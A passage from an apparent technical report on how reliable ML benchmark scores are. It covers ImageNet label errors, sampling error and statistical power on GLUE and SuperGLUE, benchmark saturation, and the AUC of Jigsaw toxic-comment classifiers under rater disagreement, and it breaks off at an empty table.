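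Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The gains also shrink when measured as relative reductions in error, so the 100% limit on accuracy does not fully explain the slowdown. NoisyStudent made 33% fewer errors than NASNet-A Large on the original labels and 24% fewer on the ReaL labels, so most of the improvement, though far from all of it, was real.

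### Learning the labellers' habits

The missing part came from models that had learned how ImageNet's labels were made. Beyer and colleagues illustrate this with the class "desktop computer". Most photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are ImageNet classes too. A model that chose at random among the correct answers would match the ImageNet label about 30% of the time, but NoisyStudent matched it 71% of the time.

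A person can't tell from a photograph of a tidy desk whether someone found it by searching for "desktop computer" or for "monitor". But the two searches probably return pictures that differ slightly in framing or style, and the training set came from the same kind of search, so a model with enough capacity can learn the difference. It then scores higher by guessing the search term, which is of no use to anyone who wants to know what is in a picture.

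A more innocent explanation is that the model predicts the most prominent object, which is also the label. Volkov and colleagues argue against this because the original label often isn't the most prominent object. Still, photographs where the label is wrong provide a clearer test, because the two explanations are hard to separate when the model and the label are both right.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used a trained model to flag items whose labels looked doubtful, then showed each flagged item to five Mechanical Turk workers along with the label the model predicted. They counted an item as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported the original label, and about half of the flagged items were errors by this standard. The estimated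 error rates averaged 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). The rate was 2.9% for IMDB film reviews and 5.8% for ImageNet.

In CIFAR-10, 0.54% of the test labels were wrong, or 54 photographs. The record model gets about 50 photographs wrong, so its errors could in principle all be due to wrong labels.

Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 ImageNet models. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking. They found the reversal only among the 1,428 photographs for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet had the best score on the original labels of these photographs but fell to 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a smaller and older design, went from last to first.

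Which of two models ranks higher on a test set can depend on how many of its items are mislabelled. Suppose that, when both are scored against corrected labels, a large model is 2 points better than a small one on photographs that were labelled correctly to begin with and 20 points worse on those that weren't. If 3% of the test set was mislabelled, the large model is still ahead by about 1.3 points, but the small model overtakes it once more than one item in eleven was mislabelled. On the original labels, the large model can lead whatever the share, because it matches so many of the wrong ones. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 at about 9%, compared with the 2.9% they had corrected in ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the small network VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 if the share of mislabelled items rises by 5 points.

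Some of this reversal is probably an artefact. ResNet-50 flagged the doubtful ImageNet labels, and a photograph entered the group of 1,428 only if the workers preferred ResNet-50's answer. This favours ResNet-50, which came second on the corrected labels, and presumably its close relative ResNet-18. The experiment is better evidence that large models match wrong labels than that small models are right.

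*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that does not depend on ResNet-50. Trained annotators relabelled 31,250 validation photographs from 625 classes, which exclude most wild animals, and accepted near-synonyms such as "laptop" for "notebook". The original label was wrong for 2,972 photographs that did contain some ImageNet object. The paper gives each model's accuracy on the old labels, on the new labels and on both at once. Accuracy on the old labels minus accuracy on both gives the share of photographs on which a model was marked correct only for repeating a wrong label.

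| Model | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels | Wrong labels it repeats | Right where the old label was wrong (one-label photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 61% | 27% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 55% | 29% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 84.1% | 87.1% | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38% | 38% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 72.6% | 29% | 39% |

EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2 learned directly from ImageNet's training labels. SigLIP 2 learned from web images and their captions, while GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 are chatbots that accept pictures. The better a model does on the original labels, the more of their mistakes it repeats. EVA-02 ranks first of 13 models overall but 12th on single-label photographs whose original label was wrong, where InternVL3.5, 11th overall, ranks first. EVA-02's total hardly changes after relabelling, but only because the points it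 loses for repeating wrong labels roughly equal those it gains elsewhere.

The accuracy formula for random label errors does not apply here, because the mistakes follow a pattern that the training set shares. Like EVA-02, a moderation classifier trained on some of a platform's past reviewer decisions and tested on others will score well partly by reproducing the reviewers' consistent mistakes. An outside model that applies the written policy more faithfully could score worse on the same test.

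### A new test set made the old way

Researchers have also worried about a different kind of overfitting. For a decade, thousands of them tested designs on the same 50,000 photographs and kept whatever scored best. Some of those choices must have worked only by luck, and if enough did, the later gains would disappear on new photographs.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set with the original method. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr around the time ImageNet's makers were collecting theirs. They gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions and screen layout, and mixed in some original validation photographs for comparison. For each class they selected ten new photographs that workers had accepted about as often as the old ones, 10,000 in all. They checked the selection by hand and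 removed the incorrect photographs they found.

Every model scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new test set, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 photographs, chance should move a score by about a point at most, so it cannot explain the drop. But the order of the models barely changed. The few swaps near the top, where the original first-placed model came third, were within the margin of error. Later models did not lose more than earlier ones, which they should have done if their designers had fitted them to the old photographs. A one-point gain on the old test set corresponded to a 1.11-point gain on the new one. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, which the same team built, the figure was 1.69.

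Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, although they had tried to match the old ones. When the team instead picked the photographs that workers accepted most often, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test set. Scores on the two versions of the new test set differed by 14 points on average, about as much as the scores of all the neural networks developed after AlexNet differed from one another. Beyer and colleagues cite later work that traced the original drop in scores to a statistical bias in how the team had matched the photographs.

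The growing advantage of later models depends partly on the choice of scale. From AlexNet to the best model, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old test set and 28.2 on the new one, but the error rate fell by 61% on the old set and 50% on the new. The order of the models is the same on either scale and is stronger evidence. It makes it very unlikely that a large part of the progress up to 2018 came from fitting the particular photographs in the test set. Recht and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that reuse of the test set had inflated all the scores by about the same amount.

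Their experiment reveals less about wrong labels. They copied the whole procedure, including the search and the yes-or-no question, so a model that had learned to guess the search term would keep much of that skill on the new photographs. Removing incorrect photographs would have caught plain errors but not the arbitrary choice of one object among several. Volkov and colleagues later estimated that at least 436 of the 10,000 new labels were wrong, by counting how often two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label and comparing this with the same count on their own corrected ImageNet labels. The best model in the 2019 experiment scored 82.9%, well below the models at 88% whose gains shrank most in the 2020 relabelling. Both results can be true, since the best models overfit the labelling even though researchers had not overfit the photographs.

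### Mistakes that turned out to be right

Label errors can also hide progress. Vasudevan and colleagues at Google reviewed every mistake that ViT-3B, a model with three billion parameters, made on 20,000 validation photographs for which an earlier team had recorded all the acceptable labels it knew of. ViT-3B scored 89.5% on the original labels and 96.3% on this subset with the fuller labels, leaving 676 apparent mistakes to review.

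Five of the researchers reviewed the model's 676 mistakes together. They looked at other photographs from the class to see where its boundaries lay, and searched the web when they were unsure. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a plain yellow car. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found that its taxis looked just like the car, and counted the answer as correct. In another, the model had answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labeled "dough". The panel decided that 298 of the mistakes were correct answers, unclear cases or labeling errors. That left 378 mistakes and raised the model's score to 97.9%.

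The panel then reviewed a stronger model, Greedy Soups, which combines several trained models into one. Before the review, its score on the updated labels was 98.1%, 0.2 points above ViT-3B's. It had given 198 answers that nobody had checked, and 92 of those were right or exposed a problem with the label. The review raised its score to 98.6% and its lead to 0.7 points. Accepted labels built from older models' answers therefore put any new model at a disadvantage until someone checks its new answers, and Vasudevan and colleagues recommend doing so regularly.

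Reviewing only a model's mistakes can raise its score but hardly ever lower it, because when the model repeats a wrong label, the answer counts as correct and the panel never sees it. The 97.9% and 98.6% figures are therefore probably a little too high.

Nearly two-thirds of the remaining errors were confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. But the panel called about 40% of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. Both models were still slightly more accurate overall than the best human labeller from an earlier study, who scored 97.4% on a sample of 1,000 photographs. The human was ahead on objects, as opposed to animals and plants, with 99.0% against 98.8% for Greedy Soups.

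Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake, and proposed them as a test on which a perfect score should be possible. Most models from AlexNet to the ResNets got between 10 and 25 right. CoCa, which scored 91.0% on the full validation set, got 42. This way of choosing photographs makes the test harder for models similar to those four than for others. Still, the panel had checked these labels closely, and the newest models made clear progress on them.

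### Scores on the 2026 labels

Several groups had corrected parts of ImageNet by 2024, and their corrections often conflicted. In an audit that year, Kisel and colleagues found that more than one group had reviewed 57% of the validation photographs, but that the groups agreed on only 33% of the full set. The groups interpreted the classes differently and disagreed about how many objects to count.

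Volkov and colleagues therefore started again with all 50,000 photographs. They trained seven annotators, who worked through groups of related classes. The annotators studied the photographs in each class before settling its definition, and drew a box around each object. At first they were told to label every object in view, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then limited the labels to objects a viewer notices immediately.

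They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of photographs that show no object from any ImageNet class. A third of all photographs have more than one correct label. The audits' estimates differ mainly in what they count. Northcutt and colleagues' 5.8% covers only errors that a model had flagged. When experts checked a sample of the photographs that the model had not flagged, the estimate rose to about 20%, but that includes many photographs whose label was correct but not the only correct one.

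On the photographs with at least one valid class, EVA-02 stays in first place, with 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new. Its lead over the runner-up, EfficientNet-L2, falls from 1.5 points to 0.9. The largest SigLIP 2 model overtakes EfficientNetV2 to take third place, and a smaller version moves from sixth to fourth. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI chatbot, gains 5.1 points, and the gap between it and EVA-02 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7. More than a quarter of the apparent gap was due to the old labels and the rule of one answer per photograph.

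The new labels may lean the other way, because annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, which was trained on captions, as SigLIP 2 was. In a second round, still under way, they see suggestions from chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced some decisions. But suggestions also corrected mistakes. In the earlier work on 625 classes, annotators re-examined difficult photographs on which GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, and in about half of the cases they adopted its answer or added it to their own.

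When two models learned from the same labels, the one that scores higher on the old ImageNet test set is usually still better on corrected labels, so the claim that late gains are illusory is too strong. The margin is smaller, though, and a lead of less than a point can vanish, as NoisyStudent's did. The old scores are least reliable for comparing a model trained on ImageNet's labels with one that was not. The error is then several points, larger than the differences researchers have spent years competing over, and it always favours the model that learned from the labels.

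## GLUE: gains too small for the test to detect

A lead of less than a point can also come from luck in which items the test includes, even when every label is right. Language researchers ran into this problem with GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English tests that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. In eight of the tests, the model chooses a class, such as whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, or whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. In the ninth, it rates how similar two sentences are. Researchers upload their model's answers to a website, which scores each test and averages the nine results into one GLUE score.

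The best GLUE score at launch was 70.0. Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated in *Human vs. Muppet* that people score 87.1. The researchers gave crowdworkers 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. The best model score reached 83.9 by late May 2019 and 88.4 by early July, passing the human estimate little more than a year after GLUE appeared.

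That baseline is easy to beat. On the Quora questions, the crowdworkers scored 80.4% accuracy and the best model scored 89.6%. Nangia and Bowman could not find simple instructions that matched the labels, whereas the model had learned them from 364,000 training examples. On the items where all five workers agreed, the average human score rose to 93.7.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight harder tasks, two of them from GLUE. People scored 89.8 and the best initial model scored 71.5. The gap closed in about 20 months. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, reported that a Google model reached 90.2 on 5 January 2021 and Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3 a day later. One SuperGLUE task has only 146 test items, so one more right answer there raises the overall score by 0.09 points, nearly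 all of Microsoft's lead.

The lead over people was no more certain. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a 2023 review of the human baselines, notes that the SuperGLUE team estimated several of them from only 100 test items each. People got 89% right on the team's yes-or-no reading task, but with a sample of 100, that figure is uncertain by several points in either direction.

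### Sampling error on SST-2

GLUE's film-review task, SST-2, has 1,821 test sentences. They are a sample of all the sentences that could have been in the test, and a model that is right on 97% of all such sentences will score a little more or less than 97% on any particular sample. The standard error measures the typical size of that deviation:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items)

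For a model with a true accuracy of 97% on SST-2, which has 1,821 test sentences, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,821), or 0.4 percentage points. About 95% of samples would give a score within two standard errors of the truth, between 96.2% and 97.8%. The model should make about 55 mistakes, with a standard error of 7. A lead of half a point is about nine sentences, so it is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

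Recall and the false-positive rate are also proportions, so the same formula applies to them, though AUC needs a different one. For recall, the sample size is the number of posts that violate the rules, and for the false-positive rate it is the number that don't. The invented moderation test at the start of the report had 1,000 posts, but only 100 violated the rules, so its recall of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. Two moderation classifiers with similar recall could easily swap places on another 1,000 posts.

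### McNemar's test: counting the disagreements

Two models usually share a test set, so an unusually easy sample raises both scores. Comparing them as if each had its own sample would exaggerate the uncertainty about the gap. McNemar's test avoids this by using only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

Suppose two models disagree in this way on 30 of the 1,821 sentences, with model A right on 20 and model B right on 10. A leads by 10 sentences, or 0.55 points. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and 30 tosses split 20 to 10 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 10% of the time. That probability is the two-sided p-value. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so they would not call this lead significant.

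The usual formula for the test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, here 10² / 30, or 3.33. This gives an approximate p-value of 0.07, but with so few disagreements the exact coin-toss calculation is safer.

The same lead can be weak or strong evidence, depending on how often the models disagree.

| Only A is right | Only B is right | A's lead | Two-sided p |
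|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.55 points | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.55 points | 0.10 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.55 points | 0.39 |
| 21 | 9 | 0.66 points | 0.04 |

The first row is typical of a model and a slightly improved version of it, which make nearly the same mistakes. The third is more like two unrelated designs. The last row shows that, on a test of this size, a different result on one sentence can be enough to move the p-value across 0.05.

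### How large a gain each test can detect

A lead that fails a significance test may still be real. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists, and researchers commonly aim for at least 80%. If model A's true advantage over B equals the one in the example, a new sample of 1,821 sentences would give a significant result only about 40% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 4,300 sentences.

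Card, Henderson and colleagues made this calculation for GLUE in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers and obtained the test-set predictions of ten strong models from the GLUE team. From these they estimated how often a new model would disagree with the best existing one, and then the smallest gain that each test could detect with 80% power.

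| Task | Test items | Best accuracy, May 2020 | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (do two news sentences match?) | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 | 1.31 |
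| QQP (Quora questions) | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest GLUE tests, the average gain researchers claimed was well below the smallest gain the test could detect. Future gains will probably be even smaller, because in many of the papers they measured theirs against models weaker than the record holder.

Card and colleagues also estimated the power of the past comparisons, predicting each one from all the others. They estimated that only 46% had adequate power and about 51% would have been significant. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test on the test set. The estimates for individual papers are rough because the model that predicted gain sizes explained only about two-thirds of the variation.

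Low power also inflates the gains that do reach significance. With 30 disagreements, the narrowest significant win is 21 to 9, a lead of 0.66 points. If the true lead is 0.55 points, every significant win overstates it. A literature made up mostly of significant wins from small tests will therefore exaggerate progress, even if every researcher is honest.

Gains can be detectable even when accuracy is high. QNLI's best score was higher than SST-2's, but QNLI's test set is three times as large, and the average claimed gain on it was more than twice the smallest gain the test could detect. Detecting gains near the top of the scale does require more test items, however. If each new model halves the errors and disagreements between the old and new models fall in proportion, going from 90% to 95% accuracy produces ten times as many disagreements as going from 99% to 99.5%. The second improvement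 therefore needs a test about ten times as large to show up equally clearly.

### Training the same model twice

McNemar's test compares two finished models, but researchers often want to know whether one method of building models is better than another. That comparison has a second source of randomness, because training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values and the order of the training examples. Two runs of the same method therefore produce different models with different scores.

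Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this variation on five tasks, including SST-2, RTE and CIFAR-10. They varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 200 models for each. The choice of examples for the training and test sets produced the most variance. Changing the starting values or the order of the examples generally produced less than half as much. Repeating the search for good training settings, which researchers rarely do, produced about as much variance as changing the starting values.

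On the classification tasks, the choice of data caused about as much variation as the standard-error formula predicts from the size of the test set alone. The total variation was about as large as the typical gap between one published record and the next. For SST-2 and RTE, the researchers started from the same copy of the language model BERT each time and repeated only the last stage of training, so their figures leave out any variation from building BERT.

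They then simulated common ways of comparing two methods. In the simplest, a researcher trains each method once and accepts the new one if it wins by at least a typical published margin. This rule accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs while keeping the same margin cut false acceptances to below 5% but raised misses to about 90%, because the margin was too large for such precise averages.

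Bouthillier and colleagues recommend training and testing both methods on the same random splits of the data and counting how often the new one wins. They accept the new method if its win rate is reliably above 50% and could plausibly exceed 75%. This rule had a false positive rate of about 5% and a false negative rate of about 30%. It needs around 29 pairs of training runs, which is practical for a small classifier but very expensive for a large language model. A platform choosing between two finished classifiers doesn't need this procedure, because the only remaining randomness is in the test sample.

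### How common saturation is

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, looked for the same pattern across the field. They gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language from Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. For 654 of these, there were enough record scores over at least a year to draw a curve of progress. Some benchmarks use several measures, which gave 1,079 curves in all. An algorithm sorted the curves by shape:

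- 460 rose steadily.
- 378, or 35%, rose early and then flattened.
- 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

A curve can flatten before models reach a ceiling. Researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or lacked a technique that someone later invented, as the 241 late jumps suggest. The data are also incomplete. Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample of papers that the website had captured only about a third of all record results.

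Akhtar and colleagues (2026) placed 14 of the 29 saturated language benchmarks in the highest grade of saturation. They found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The four benchmarks with private test sets did no better than the public ones, but four are too few to show much.

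Akhtar and colleagues also found less saturation in benchmarks with more test items. This follows partly from their definition, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap between two models counts as more distinct. The smaller standard error is also how a larger test helps in practice.

### Error bars, harder items and larger tests

Error bars are the easiest remedy. They don't make a test more sensitive, but they stop readers from treating a gain of nine sentences as progress. A standard error beside each score helps, but it is a poor guide to the gap between two models that make similar mistakes. It is more useful to report how many sentences each model got right that the other got wrong, such as 20 and 10. Outsiders can't work out these counts from a leaderboard that publishes only scores. Card and colleagues recommend that researchers release their trained models,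 or that leaderboards publish the models' answers on a validation set.

Harder items widen the gaps between models' scores again. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark when it launches, and considers a benchmark too easy to be useful if they already score 80%. Low starting scores leave room for large gains, which are easy to detect, but they do not reduce sampling error, since scores of 3% and 97% have the same standard error on the same number of items. That room can disappear quickly, as it did on SuperGLUE. Akhtar and colleagues found that crowdsourced benchmarks were more often saturated than ones written by experts, though the crowdsourced ones were also older.

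Building a test from difficult cases has two drawbacks. First, people scored only 80% on SuperGLUE's task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so some items may be hard because their answers are debatable. Second, the test no longer estimates performance on ordinary material. A moderation team could use a set of borderline posts to choose between two classifiers, but not to predict how many harmless posts either one would flag in a day.

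A test with four times as many items has half the standard error, and the 390,965 Quora questions are enough to detect a gain of about a tenth of a point. Card and colleagues suggest expanding SST-2 and MRPC or retiring them.

However, a larger test does not raise the ceiling set by wrong labels if the new labels come from the same process as the old ones. It only measures that ceiling more precisely. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 2.9% of the labels in a different set of film reviews were wrong. If SST-2 has a similar share, the best models may already be at its ceiling, and adding sentences would not show further progress. The crowdworkers' score of 97.8% on SST-2 is too imprecise to settle whether they are, because it comes from 500 sentences and has a standard error of 0.7 points.

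When models have learned the labellers' habits, as some did on ImageNet, a larger test can be more misleading. Suppose 2% of a two-class test's labels are wrong. On the correctly labelled items, model A makes 1% errors and model B 1.5%. On the wrongly labelled ones, A repeats the wrong label 20% of the time and B 60%. A's true accuracy is 1.3 points higher, but B scores 0.3 points higher on the test. With 1,821 items, B's lead is about six sentences, which is small enough to ignore. With 100,000 items it is about 310, and McNemar's test would find it highly significant even though B is the worse model.

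Comparing two models on a two-class test requires checking only the labels of items on which they disagree, because an item on which they agree adds the same amount to both scores, whatever its label. In the example of 20 wins against 10, an expert could settle which model was ahead on that test set by rechecking 30 of the 1,821 labels, without seeing which model gave which answer. If six of A's 20 wins turned out to rest on wrong labels, and none of B's did, B would lead by 16 to 14. At the same rate of disagreement, a test of 100,000 sentences would need about 1,650 checks.

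## Jigsaw's toxic comments: near-perfect scores and divided raters

Rechecking labels can settle a comparison between two classifiers only if someone can tell which label is right. Careful people often disagree about how to label rude comments, yet classifiers scored nearly perfectly on Jigsaw's dataset, the best-known test of toxic comment detection.

Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, ran the test from December 2017 to March 2018 as a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. More than 4,500 teams took part. The comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had marked each comment with whichever of six labels applied: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Teams estimated the probability that each label applied to each comment, and their score was the average of the six AUCs. The winner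 scored 0.9885.

*Kaggle: Learning and Reflection from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, a competitor's account, reports that the contest began with log loss before switching to AUC. Log loss penalises probabilities that are too high or too low, and teams found that they could improve it by rescaling their probabilities without ranking the comments any better. Rescaling doesn't affect AUC, which depends only on the ranking. Jigsaw also had to collect a new test set because part of the original data was already public. The new comments differed slightly from the training comments, and the winning methods coped well with that difference.

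### From 0.9880 to 0.9885

An AUC of 0.9885 means that the classifier misorders 1.15% of pairs in which one comment has a label and the other doesn't. Counting misordered pairs makes the gaps between entries easier to interpret.

| Entry | Mean AUC | Misordered pairs per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | 0.9821 | 179 |
| Winners' basic neural network | 0.9862 | 138 |
| A top-1% team's combination of about 35 models | 0.9872 | 128 |
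| Winners' network with translated comments | 0.9874 | 126 |
| Winners, before the last step | 0.9880 | 120 |
| Winners, final | 0.9885 | 115 |

The competitor's own team finished in the top 1% and missed a gold medal by 0.0002. The teams ahead of it, about 45 at most, all scored within 0.0013 of one another. The team in 3,355th place still scored 0.97, according to clist.by, a site that tracks contest standings.

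The winners translated comments into French, German and Spanish and back into English to produce paraphrases. They trained on these paraphrases and also averaged their predictions over several versions of each test comment. Finally, they labelled the test comments with their model, added them to the training data and trained again, a method called pseudo-labelling. Pseudo-labelling helps most when the test comments differ from the training comments, because the model then trains on the new kind of text. A platform could do the same with its own unlabelled posts, but the gain would depend on how much those posts differed from its training data.

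That last step removed five misordered pairs in 10,000, or about 4% of those left. Going from the linear classifier to the winners cut misordered pairs by a substantial 36%, but it took a great deal of computing, and the competitor thought the linear classifier was arguably more practical. Single models have since come close to the winning score. Hanu's *toxic bert* lists 0.98636 for Detoxify, a toxicity classifier that anyone can download.

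When a label is rare, a classifier that misorders even a few pairs in a hundred can leave moderators with a lot to read. Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, counted 689 threats among the contest's 223,549 comments. A classifier with an AUC of 0.9885 on threats would rank an average of about 2,560 other comments above each threat, and one with an AUC of 0.9880 would rank about 2,670 above each. A few badly misjudged threats can account for most of that average, so most threats may rank much higher.

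### Sampling error of an AUC

The standard error of accuracy depends on the number of test items. For AUC, Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that treats the two classes separately. With *A* for the AUC, *P* for the number of positives and *N* for the number of negatives, it reads:

standard error² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*P* − 1)(Q₁ − *A*²) + (*N* − 1)(Q₂ − *A*²)] / (*P* × *N*)

Here Q₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the probability that two random positives both score higher than the same random negative. Q₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. When negatives vastly outnumber positives, only the last term matters, and the formula shrinks to:

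standard error ≈ √[*A*²(1 − *A*) / ((1 + *A*) × *P*)]

Adding another 100,000 harmless comments would hardly improve the estimate, because the uncertainty comes from which few hundred threats happened to be in the test.

The table applies the formula to each label at an AUC of 0.9885, as if the whole collection had been the test set.

| Label | Comments | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|---|
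| Toxic | 21,384 | 0.0005 |
| Obscene | 12,140 | 0.0007 |
| Insult | 11,304 | 0.0007 |
| Identity hate | 2,117 | 0.0016 |
| Severe toxic | 1,962 | 0.0017 |
| Threat | 689 | 0.0029 |

If the errors on the six labels are independent, the average of the six AUCs has a standard error of 0.0006. The real figure is larger because one comment can carry several labels, so the errors tend to be correlated, and because the test set was only part of the collection. With a third of the comments, the standard error of the average would be about 0.0011. With 200 threats in the test set, the AUC for the threat label alone would have a standard error of 0.0053.

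These figures are for a single score. The teams shared a test set, so the gap between two teams is more certain than either score. The standard error of the gap is that of one score times √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between the two scores across test samples. With *r* at 0.9 and a standard error of 0.0011 for each score, the gap has a standard error of 0.0005, the same size as the gain from the winners' last step. That gain is between a model and a retrained version of itself, so *r* could well be 0.98 or higher, in which case the gain is probably real. For models from different teams, *r* is probably lower.

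The team's scores suggest that luck played a large part in its result. Kaggle shows entrants their score on one part of the test set during a contest and ranks them on the rest. From the first part to the second, the team's linear classifier gained 0.0008, its tree-based model lost 0.0013, and its two best neural networks swapped places. Some of this comes from tuning models to the visible part, but the changes are several times larger than the 0.0002 by which the team missed a gold medal.

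### What the remaining errors were

Van Aken and colleagues combined neural networks with simpler classifiers for the contest data. The combined model had an AUC of 0.983, but its average F1 over the six labels was only 0.79. Its recall was 0.88 and its precision was 0.74, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong by the official labels.

To find out why, they read a random 200 of its 1,794 misses and 200 of its 1,581 false alarms on the "toxic" label. They judged that 23% of the missed comments were not toxic by Jigsaw's definition, which covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion. In one of these, an editor told another that there is never a reason to call someone an idiot. They judged that 53% of the false alarms were toxic, including one that called its reader "a dumb Russian". If these shares hold for all 3,375 mistakes, about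 37% of the mistakes are due to doubtful labels.

Among toxic comments that the models missed and whose labels were judged sound, half contained no common swear word, as in "she looks like a horse". About 30% contained rare or misspelt words, and 21% were rhetorical questions. Among the false alarms with sound labels, 60% contained swear words, including an apology whose writer insulted only themselves. Better language models could fix many of these mistakes, and today's models are far better at reading such sentences than the networks of 2018, but they can't fix the doubtful labels.

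Doubtful labels also limit AUC. They amount to roughly 410 comments wrongly labelled toxic and 840 wrongly labelled harmless. If those were random mistakes, Menon and colleagues' formula would cap the AUC on "toxic" at 0.988 for a test set as large as the whole collection, and lower for a smaller one. But the doubtful comments are mostly borderline, and a good classifier gives borderline comments middling scores, so the wrong labels reduce its AUC only a little. The real ceiling is therefore probably higher than the formula's, and the winning score may be fairly close to it.

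The 37% is uncertain because the researchers relied on their own judgement and Jigsaw had not published official definitions of the six labels. They also read only comments on which the classifier and the label disagreed, so they could not find wrong labels that the classifier had also predicted. In a second dataset, of tweets, they doubted only about one in ten of the labels that the classifier disagreed with.

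### Scoring a classifier against every rater

Calling a label doubtful assumes that there is a right answer, whereas Gordon, Zhou and colleagues started from the raters' judgments. They used 1.8 million comments from another Jigsaw contest, held in 2019. As *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias in Toxic Comment Detection* (2019) describes, up to ten raters judged each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". The official label was "toxic" if at least half of the raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic", and about 92% of comments did not meet that threshold.

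The official label doesn't show the size of the majority, so a comment that four raters in ten find toxic gets the same label as one that nobody does. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) replace that label with an estimate of what each rater really thinks, then calculate how many raters would agree with the classifier.

The first step is to estimate how often raters contradict themselves. Some votes are slips: a rater misreads the comment, clicks the wrong button or has a passing change of mind. The researchers want each rater's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked many times. The Jigsaw data include 100,696 ratings in which someone judged the same comment again. If a rater slips with probability *p*, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Calling that rate *r*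 and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

People contradict themselves more on disputed comments, so the researchers sorted comments into 20 bands by how the votes split and calculated *p* for each. In the band where 55% to 60% of raters voted "toxic", repeat answers differed 29.1% of the time, which makes *p* 17.6%. The average *p* over the dataset was 12.2%.

The second step corrects the vote for slips. Suppose six in ten raters called a comment toxic. If *s* is the share who really think so, the expected share of toxic votes is *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*. Setting that to 0.6 and *p* to 0.176 gives an *s* of 0.65, so a 60–40 split in votes becomes a 65–35 split in opinions. If there are fewer dissenting votes than slips alone would produce, the method treats the raters as unanimous.

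In the last step, the researchers draw ten opinions for each comment from the corrected split and score the classifier against all of them. If a comment has a 65–35 split, the classifier's answer can agree with at most 65% of the people.

They first applied this to an oracle, an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. By the usual scoring it is perfect.

| What the oracle is scored against | AUC | Precision | Recall |
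|---|---|---|---|
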